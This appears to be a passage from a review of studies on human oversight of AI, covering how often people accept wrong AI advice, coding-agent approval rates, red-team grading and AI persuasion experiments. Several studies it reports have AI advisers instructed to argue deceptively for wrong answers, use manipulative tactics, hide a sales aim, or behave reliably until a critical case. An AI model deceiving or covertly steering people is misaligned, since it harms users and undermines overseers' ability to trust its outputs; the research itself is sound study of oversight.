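| 1: GPT-4.5 | one they were least sure of | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | one they were least sure of | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
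| 3: GPT-4.5 | one they had right and were surest of | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | one they had right and were surest of | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | one they were sure of | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another person | one they were sure of | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

With feedback, the 123 students in the first experiment learned from the adviser's errors. When the always-wrong adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate rose to 61% in the fifth, probably because they knew little about that question.

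Without feedback, the 128 students in the second experiment adopted the adviser's answer about 90% of the time, whether it had been right in all four earlier conversations or in none. Jones and colleagues had predicted that people would pick up enough clues from the conversations to become warier of a bad adviser, but found no sign of this.

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by using, as the fifth question, the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, at an average slider setting of 95%. The adviser argued for the wrong answer, so every adoption was a false acceptance. With feedback, students adopted the wrong answer 67% of the time if the adviser had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures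 were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Feedback helped students resist an adviser that had always been wrong, but it seems to have made them more likely to follow one that was wrong after being right four times. Among students with the previously reliable adviser, 67% of those who received feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who did not. An overseer who sensibly learns from an AI's record can still be misled by an AI that behaves well until an important case.

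Half of the students in the third experiment had no conversation with the AI and saw only a sentence stating which answer it recommended. They adopted the wrong answer 17% of the time, against 42% for those who had a conversation. Among students given feedback, these hints were also followed more often when the AI had a good record (25% against 6%), so people may simply have been learning how much to rely on the AI's answer, as they would with any other cue.

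The fourth experiment recruited adults online and gave some of them a human adviser. People adopted the AI's answer in 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on AI mostly starts high and falls when people see errors. This fits the second experiment, where students who never saw a confirmed error kept accepting advice. A good record may still increase reliance. In an unplanned comparison that balanced true and false advice, adoption of the AI's answer rose from 74% to 90%.

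Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were more confident and more accurate in their first answers, but no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The AI was more successful at persuading participants when its first message flattered them, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery was not randomly assigned, however, so this doesn't show that it caused the success.

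### Whether ratings were more sensitive than behaviour

After the fifth conversation, participants rated the adviser on several seven-point scales. The first two experiments gave these averages.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often it was incorrect, with feedback | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Reliability, with feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
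| How often it was incorrect, without feedback | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Reliability, without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Without feedback, students still judged that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the other two, but they followed all three equally often in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues conclude that when ratings and behaviour differed, the ratings were generally more sensitive to the adviser's quality.

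The evidence for this is somewhat uneven. Without feedback, the differences in reliability ratings could be due to chance, so the adviser's record showed up in estimates of its past errors rather than in willingness to rely on it. In the third experiment, the error estimates no longer differed without feedback, but students instead rated the always-wrong adviser less persuasive and more deceptive. Each survey contained six such ratings, and different ones stood out each time.

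Students' behaviour was also more sensitive to the adviser's accuracy than the fifth conversation alone suggests. Over the first four conversations of the second experiment, students who disagreed with the always-right adviser adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 53% for the always-wrong one. They had no feedback, but they had firm views on these questions and often resisted a false argument. Their ratings at the end covered all five conversations. A student who had already rejected one of the adviser's answers had an obvious reason to report that it made errors, so her rating may partly reflect that earlier rejection.

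These refusals didn't make students warier the next time. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That would be a serious weakness in an overseer, who may catch several errors and still treat the next output as if the system had made none.

Even students who knew that the adviser was often wrong could not tell why. With feedback, they rated "it made errors" at 5.7 and the true explanation, "it was instructed to argue for an incorrect answer", at 5.9. An overseer who mistakes deliberate deception for honest error may check a few facts when she ought to stop using the system.

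### Was it incoherent to follow the adviser?

In a two-option task, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the option it doesn't recommend. In the fifth conversation, that meant keeping their first answer, but only 39% of the students who had seen four confirmed errors did so.

Four errors don't prove that an adviser is always wrong, however. Let a be the student's probability that the adviser is right on the next question. If she starts out thinking that any value of a is equally likely, four errors in a row bring it down to 1/6. Before the fifth conversation, the average student gave her own answer about 60% and the other answer 40%. When the adviser argues for the other answer, Bayes' rule gives

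odds that the adviser's answer is right = (0.4/0.6) × a/(1 − a).

If the adviser's accuracy, a, is 1/6, its answer has a 12% chance of being right, and the participant should keep her own. If a is 1/2, the advice is uninformative and the chance stays at 40%. Assuming the two possible mistakes are equally bad, she should adopt the adviser's answer only if a is above 60%. Accuracy that high is hard to reconcile with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 for how often the adviser was wrong.

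The argument itself could change this if the student finds it sound. Starting from 12%, she would need to think that a right answer is at least seven and a half times as likely as a wrong one to come with an argument that seems sound.

The arguments were far less informative than that. Across all three groups in the first experiment, students adopted the adviser's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Their accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Students who followed the adviser may have been consistent but wrong about how well they could judge an argument on an unfamiliar subject. Persuasiveness is somewhat informative when people have firm views. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that for people who were 90% confident at the start, the AI was 17 percentage points more likely to persuade them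 of a true answer than of a false one. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point.

On the fifth question, students' stated confidence rose along with their acceptance. Their average slider setting went from 21% to 76%. As interpreted earlier, this means the probability they gave of being right rose from about 60% to 88%. Students rated their confidence in the answer they had just chosen, and the bottom of the scale meant even odds, so their stated confidence could not have contradicted their choice. The mismatch is between their acceptance of one answer and their opinion of the adviser as a whole.

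The timing of the ratings makes even that mismatch harder to interpret. Students rated the adviser after the fifth conversation, and in the first experiment they had by then learned whether its last answer was right. For about half of them, that answer was the adviser's fifth error. Some may have followed the adviser, learned that they had been wrong again and only then given it a low rating. Asking students just before the fifth conversation how likely the adviser was to be right would have avoided the problem.

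The 61% figure comes from about 36 students, so its margin of error is around plus or minus 16 points. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The students were also not paid for accuracy. The reliability item asked what they would do in a real situation, but wrong answers in the exercise had no consequences, so they may have followed an adviser they would have ignored if the answer had mattered.

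The third experiment is a better test of whether people act on a low opinion, because the students had firm answers of their own. After four confirmed errors, 21% still gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The chance rate was only about 3%, but Jones and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the two (p = .067). The other 79% of these students kept their answers, as their experience gave them reason to. The gap between people's low opinion of an adviser and their willingness to follow it was widest when they knew least themselves, which is usually when they consult an AI.

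### High trust with control retained

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports the opposite gap, in which people say they trust an AI but won't hand over the task. The participants were 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them in computer science. They watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. They also inspected a response presented as an AI's and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then said whether, for a similar video in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check its output independently, or delegate fully.

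| Trust rating | Reject | Use and check | Delegate fully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 88 | 84 | 3 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Students gave a rating of 3 or 4 in 217 of the 392 trials. They chose to keep control in 172 of those (79.3%). Students gave a lower rating and delegated fully in only three trials.

The 79.3% figure (172 of 217 trials) depends heavily on what counts as a mismatch. In 146 of the 172 trials, students chose to use the AI and check it, which is compatible with trusting it. If only outright rejection contradicts a high rating, the figure is 26 of 217, or 12%. Checking also took no effort, because the students were describing a future task they would never have to do. An overseer who loses nothing by checking should check anything she isn't certain of, even if she thinks it is 95% likely to be right.

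The study by Chiatti and colleagues compares a statement about the system with a statement about a plan. As they stress, no participant actually delegated anything. The question about plans is close to the reliability question in the survey by Jones and colleagues, so the two results could be reconciled if people are cautious when they describe what they would do with an AI but much less cautious when they see an answer and a plausible argument for it.

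When a student's trust rating was one point above her own average, the odds that she planned a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). The odds of planning stronger delegation also rose by about 22% with each video in the session, although trust showed no matching trend. The students may have been getting used to the AI or getting tired, and the design can't separate the two.

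*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied actual delegation in a trivia tournament that put 23 experienced players into teams with AI agents, and it recorded two kinds of decision. In one phase, an AI teammate could answer for the team without anyone seeing its answer first, unless the team had muted it. In the other, the players gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. A muted AI still made suggestions in this phase, so a team could stop it from answering alone and still use its advice.

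Teams muted their AIs often, in 30% to 100% of cases depending on the theme of the round, and eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so. In hindsight, 73% of mutings came after the best moment. Gor and colleagues report that when teams could inspect a suggestion, they dropped a correct answer for an incorrect one only 1.7% of the time, and that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer.

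The 1.7% covers only questions on which the players began with the right answer, so it is not a false acceptance rate. In about half of all cases, they had no answer or weren't confident in one, and they then adopted an AI's suggestion 96% of the time. The AI was right in 73% of those cases. Teams therefore accepted a wrong answer from the AI in roughly 13% of all their decisions because they had nothing better. The players were experts with prizes at stake, teammates to argue with and a running record of each AI's mistakes, yet on unfamiliar questions they deferred about as readily as the students did.

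### Trust ratings taken before the decision

In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems and received $0.10 for every correct final answer. On each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was correct, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem, so the rating couldn't be a reaction to that decision.

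Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by the preceding trust rating and calculated a switch rate for each group. The correlation between trust level and switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the experiment. Higher trust also correlated with more false acceptance (0.50 to 0.78). Doctors who disagreed with an incorrect AI diagnosis still accepted it 26% of the time at high trust and 8% at lower trust. At low trust, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses they had disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise.

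These correlations differ greatly from the r = .25 that Spillner and colleagues found between trust ratings and switch rates. Much of the difference arises because averaging within each trust level removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Feedback may explain some of the rest, since people who see the AI fail can lower their rating and their reliance together, and participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues never learned whether the AI had been right. This explanation fits the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which both ratings and adoption followed the adviser's record when there was feedback. But no experiment has calculated the correlation in the same way with and without feedback.

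Even a strong correlation across trust levels doesn't establish that trust caused the switching. Someone who generally dislikes AI contributes many decisions to the low-trust groups and may reject advice for reasons unrelated to the last few problems.

The ratings did help in deciding when to intervene. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a language model that gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was below 5 and reasons for the other answer when it was above 8. With about 30 people in each group, users with high trust accepted wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 56% for a model that never adapted, and users with low trust rejected correct advice 44% of the time, compared with 65%. In another version, a forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced mistakes. The researchers then tried to replace the questionnaire by estimating trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar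 records. Their best estimate correlated with the ratings at only about 0.5, so asking people provided information that the records did not.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Measuring the switch rate requires a two-step procedure in which people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In March 2026, Spillner and colleagues reported an experiment on the effects of this procedure. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict which students would drop out, using grades, family background and tuition debts. About half saw the AI's prediction at once, and the rest had to make their own prediction first.

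In a study by Spillner and colleagues, people accepted wrong AI advice more often when they had to commit to their own answer first. The effect was large enough that it would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong prediction to about 61%. Answering first might be expected to make people think for themselves, and Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced both acceptance of wrong advice and reported trust. One possible reason for the increase in the Spillner study is that people who had already struggled with a case were more open to help with it.

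All participants saw the same 15 students, and the AI was wrong about only four of them, so the result could depend on those four students. It still suggests some caution about switch rates in general. Jones and colleagues, Srinivasan and Thomason, and Gor and colleagues all had people answer before seeing the AI's answer. If answering first makes people more receptive to bad advice on some tasks and less on others, the switch rates in these studies may not apply to ordinary use, where people usually see the AI's answer before forming their own.

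The two-step procedure increased false acceptance without changing the average trust rating, so a designer who tested it with a questionnaire alone would have missed the increase. Its effect on trust depended on whether the AI explained its predictions. With explanations, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 in the two-step group and 3.09 in the one-step group. Without explanations, it was 3.20 and 3.25, respectively. People who said they knew more about university studies reported more trust in the AI but relied on it no more than others did.

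### Approvals outside the laboratory

Many coding agents ask permission before they act, so their everyday use produces a large record of acceptance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show its user a command and wait for approval before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of requests. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

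Careful users could also produce an approval rate this high. If one command in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them and someone who read nothing would approve 100%. The false acceptance rate is much more informative, and Anthropic measured it in an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so the false acceptance rate was 86%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

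Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not harm anything of their own, so approving without reading may have been reasonable for them. The fall in refusals looks like habit, but it may also arise because testers who click quickly get through more requests in a session. Nobody asked the testers how safe they thought the command was, so we can't tell whether they misjudged it or didn't read it.

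Users of Claude Code are evidently capable of refusing, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern what the user wants built, not whether the plan is safe. Still, a single trust rating for Claude Code could not have predicted both figures. The approval rate also omits requests that users chose not to see, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Anthropic gives no trust ratings for these users, so the field figures can't show whether people approve commands from a system they say they distrust.

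Acceptance is harder to observe in ordinary conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify how people replied to 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of cases, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The study counts the rest as accepting, which means only that the user carried on without a visible objection. Someone who confirmed the claim in another window before asking her next question would count as having accepted it unchecked.

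Step-by-step approval may also stop being a good measure of oversight as people gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often. The headline attributes the change to growing trust, but experienced users could equally have grown tired of the requests, or found that watching the agent and stopping it when necessary works better than approving commands one at a time.

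## Red-teaming and manipulation tests: what people report and what they do

Developers use people to approve what a model does, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, and to find out how dangerous the model is. In red-teaming, a *grader* decides whether an attack succeeded. A grader who passes a hazardous output as safe has made a false acceptance. In a manipulation test, a *participant* talks with a model that is trying to change her mind or get her to do something, such as sign a petition.

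### Graders who disagree about harm

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from Anthropic's early models. At each turn, the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, then at the end rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three other people later rated 1,000 of these conversations on the same scale.

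The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which discounts the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa among the tester and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and all others as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester. Testers called about 35% of their attempts successful. If that rate held in the reviewed sample, two raters would agree by chance 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they agreed in about 77% of conversations on whether the attempt had succeeded.

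Testers evidently judged their own success a little differently than outsiders did, though we can't tell from an agreement figure whether they rated it higher or lower. Some may also have been unable to judge whether they had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that crowdworkers could tell whether a model's dangerous technical instructions would work.

The testers' choices and their ratings led to different conclusions about whether larger models were safer. The researchers trained a scoring model on the choices between replies. By its scores, models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, but the self-ratings showed no clear trend with size. The scores aren't clearly more reliable, because RLHF had trained these same models to maximise them. On both measures, the hardest models to attack were those that drafted 16 replies and kept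 the least harmful. That finding is more convincing because the testers' ratings didn't depend on the scoring model.

The definition of success can matter as much as the grader. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their criteria from earlier datasets or grading tools without stating them. It then graded the harmfulness of the same outputs in eight ways. The choice of grader and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and one set of English prompts, so it can't show how often a ranking would reverse.

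### The errors of an automated grader

Benchmarks now produce too many responses for people to read, so language models do most of the grading. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a system gives hazardous responses to plain requests, and how often it does so when the same requests are rewritten to get past its safeguards. A group of language models grades the responses. The researchers checked these grades against people's labels for 859 responses.

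The automated grader judged 16.4% of the hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as hazardous. The imbalance was partly deliberate, because the researchers considered it worse to pass a hazardous response than to flag a safe one and tuned the grader accordingly.

The human labels also have weaknesses. Nine people graded the same 40 responses, and the reliability of their final verdicts was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A single person then labelled the other 819. The nine agreed much less on the two judgments behind each verdict, whether the response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable (0.54) and whether it gave material help (0.63). In most categories a response counts as hazardous if it gets the worst score on either judgment, so two people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. The 0.88 also isn't evidence of progress from the 0.55 in 2022, because the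 responses, graders and instructions all differed.

The error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. Maple and colleagues report that the share of hazardous responses rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% for rewritten ones. A grader that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report 37.9% as hazardous even if every response were safe. So the grader must have wrongly flagged at most about 19% of the benchmark's safe responses, half the measured rate. One likely reason is that the labelled responses, which came from only 15 underlying requests, included more borderline cases and fewer plain refusals than the responses to the benchmark's 264 requests. If so, the 16.4% may not apply to the benchmark either.

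Three of the eight systems appeared safer on rewritten requests than on plain ones. These systems may have recognised the trick or failed to understand the request, or the grader may have failed to understand the response. The grader returns a verdict with no confidence score, so the researchers couldn't check whether it was less confident about these cases, or pass the doubtful ones to a person.

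### Beliefs and acts in manipulation tests

Early persuasion tests measured what people said and what they did in separate tasks. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on an open model from Google, describes several. In one, participants said whether the model seemed funny, among other traits. Another measured how much money they agreed to donate. In a third, the model tried to shift participants' beliefs, and it was significantly worse than a human at persuading them of wrong answers. Because the tasks were separate, they can't show whether the people who liked the model were also the ones who agreed to donate.

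Google DeepMind later measured stated views and decisions in the same people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Most then talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group and gave it only the goal with another. A control group read cards that also favoured one side. Everyone rated their view again and then faced two decisions, one involving their own bonus money.

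| Subject | Stated belief | Decision without money | Decision with money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | moved | signing a petition: moved | donating: no detectable effect |
| Investment | moved | seeing an adviser: no detectable effect | staking a bonus on one's own plan: moved |
| Supplements | mixed | seeing an adviser: no detectable effect | paying for a trial: no detectable effect |

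The effects are relative to the cards. For supplements, more people changed sides when the model was told to manipulate them, but a model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned towards. Measuring only beliefs would have shown some effect on all three subjects, while measuring only decisions about money would have shown one just for investments.

The petition result confirms the belief result less strongly than it appears to. The researchers always offered a petition that matched the participant's final stated view, and counted signatures that supported the model's goal. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in the control group and 60 of 100 in an AI group end up agreeing with the model's goal, and that half the people on each side of the issue sign the petition they are offered. Then 25 people in the control group and 30 in the AI group sign a petition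 supporting the model's goal, even though the conversation made nobody more willing to sign.

Seeing an adviser is also hard to interpret, because someone the AI has persuaded may want help carrying out her plan, while someone with doubts may want a second opinion. If the AI persuades more people and leaves fewer with doubts, the number who see an adviser may not change.

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to count replies in the policy conversations that contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. These cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in their effect on policy beliefs or petitions. Grading only the transcripts would therefore have led to a different conclusion than measuring only the participants.

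### When the AI argues for the act itself

In the DeepMind policy experiments, the models argued about a policy, and the researchers handled the requests to sign a petition or donate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested models that made the request themselves. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain, a model tried to get each participant to sign a real petition, for instance on nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. Signing required a name and an email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Support for the petitions also rose, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

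On average, then, attitudes and actions shifted in the same direction, but the size of one effect barely predicted the size of the other across versions of the AI. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for gaining signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies).

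That is a good reason not to use attitudes to rank models by their effect on behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the two effects are unrelated. With only eight strategies, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.18 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on signing were also similar, so sampling error could hide a real relationship.

The separation is more believable because attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. For a supporter who signs afterward, the conversation may have provided a reason to act without changing what she believes. In terms of the acceptance threshold, it may have changed how much she had to gain or lose by signing, but not her probability.

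*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved participants' views on policy by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more. In a separate experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

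The AI was a little less than twice as effective as the canvassers in the attitude experiment and more than three times as effective in the donation experiment. But the two experiments used different topics and gave the model different instructions, and they can't show whether the people whose views moved furthest would also have given the most. The donation result may differ from DeepMind's because the model here asked for money for a famous charity, whereas DeepMind's participants discussed a policy and were then presented with an organisation they had never heard of.

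Among people who answered again after five to ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But people had already made the original donations, and a test that measures irreversible acts should count them even if the belief behind them fades.

Participants were also bad at judging how truthful a persuader had been. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with how much participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up, so a survey question about honesty would have been nearly useless for finding the dishonest persuaders.

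### Steered choices that people did not notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) asked 2,012 regular readers to pick an e-book to receive. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

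| How the participant chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The promoting chatbot nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices, but only 22.3% of its users reported any bias. Chatbot users were also no more confident than search engine users that their book suited them. A test based only on those reports would have found little cause for concern, even though the effect on choices was the largest of any study in this section.

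The detection score probably understates what people knew. It reached only 35.1% even when the sponsored books were labelled on screen, and many of those participants may have seen the label without thinking of it as bias. For the same reason, a low score without labels doesn't prove that participants were unaware the chatbot was selling something.

Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction, since the people it steered kept their books as often as the others did. But most participants may simply not have cared much which book they got. About two-thirds preferred a dollar, and people are easy to steer when they care little about the options. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated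 the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a promoting chatbot. Some participants apparently minded the sponsorship, but most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

### What a test of attitudes alone can establish

Some persuasion tests measure attitudes but not actions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069). Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

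The experiment is good evidence that occasional covert remarks change stated opinions very little. The effect was small partly because 40% of the people assigned to receive such remarks never did. The tenfold difference is also partly due to timing, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose covert chatbot had a chance to raise the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099, although this comparison was unplanned.

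The researchers also express the two effects as shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote. They calculated these figures from the same survey, counting anyone who supported a payment of $1,500 a month as voting for it and everyone else as voting against. Nobody voted, so the figures are the same change in attitude in more familiar units and add no evidence about behaviour.

The design also leaves out people who already agree with the chatbot, whose behaviour may be easiest to change. The chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, except when the participant began neutral. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. A chatbot that urged one party's supporters to turn out could affect an election without changing anyone's attitudes, and this experiment would not have detected it.

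Velez and colleagues recorded one kind of behaviour, how much people used the chatbot. Those with the covert version said they were less willing to go on using it (by 0.113 standard deviations) and were more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them. But neither their trust ratings nor the number of messages they sent detectably differed from the control group's. Taken alone, the stated intentions would suggest that covert persuasion drives users away, while the usage figures would suggest that it doesn't. The usage figures are the weaker evidence here because the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, so participants who had gone off the chatbot still had a reason to keep talking to it until the payments stopped.

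## AI models as judges: reported confidence and verdicts

The automated grader in the MLCommons benchmark returned verdicts with no measure of confidence. Researchers can get such a measure from most AI judges in several ways, but these methods can give very different numbers for the same verdict.

### Four measures for one judge

A *verbal probability* is a number that the judge writes in its reply, such as 85%. A *token probability* is the probability the model assigns to a possible next token before writing it. Researchers can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict belongs. *Agreement across samples* is the share of repeated runs that reach the same verdict. The *verdict* is the choice itself, and researchers can attach stakes to it by asking the model to bet or to decide whether to defer to someone else.

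When the judge is an AI model, a program often accepts whatever scores above a threshold, so the way developers measure confidence can determine which answers are accepted. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and 13 other models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 63% of the time. Its calibration error was 26 points for verbal probabilities, 35 for agreement across ten samples and 34 for token probabilities. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 90% by the verbal measure and 98% by the other two.

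Suppose a developer accepts a verdict when confidence exceeds 95%. Only about 1% of GPT-4.1's verdicts would qualify by verbally stated confidence, but at least 80% of its verdicts on the same questions would qualify by agreement across samples. Agreement averaged 98%, so at most one verdict in five was not unanimous.

Token probabilities aren't necessarily a purer record of a model's belief than its written confidence, because the prompt alone can favour some answers. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured the probabilities an agent gave to four possible moves before it had written any reasoning. When the agent later moved right, that move had started at 66%. When it later moved up or down, the move it chose had started at only 14%.

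### Overconfidence on JudgeBench

These are the results for seven of the 14 judges, with calibration errors in percentage points and bins weighted by size.

| Judge | Accuracy with verbal confidence | Error, verbal | Error, agreement | Error, token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 | 13 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | not reported |
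| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 31 | 15 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

Agreement across samples gave a larger calibration error than verbal confidence for nine of the 14 judges. The reply format may explain this, because the prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation. A model that answers at once mostly repeats its most likely token, so ten runs give little more than a rough estimate of the token probability. A reasoning model works through the problem before it replies, and its runs can diverge. Agreement had the smaller error for DeepSeek-R1 and both smaller models trained to imitate it.

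GPT-4.1's stated confidence was still informative. It was within ten points of either end of the scale (presumably above 90% in practice) for 38% of verdicts, and 83% of those were correct, compared with 63% overall.

The weakest judges scored below the 50% expected from choosing at random between two answers. If Mistral-Nemo's 20% counted only wrong choices, reversing its verdicts would give 80%. More likely, the scoring also counted something else as an error, such as a verdict that changed when the two answers swapped places. In that case, the calibration errors at the bottom of the table partly measure inconsistency.

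Tian and colleagues also gave one model the other models' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations and asked it to decide. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy was 86% and calibration error was 6 points, compared with 80% and 11 points for a simple majority vote. GPT-4o did much worse in the same role. It overruled the majority 118 times, was wrong in 112 of those cases, and finished with the same accuracy it had when judging alone.

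### Recalibrating a judge for a new task

If a judge is predictably overconfident, developers can correct its stated probabilities with a formula. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of each probability by a constant. With a constant of 2, a stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Developers choose the constants using questions with known answers, then apply the formula to other questions.

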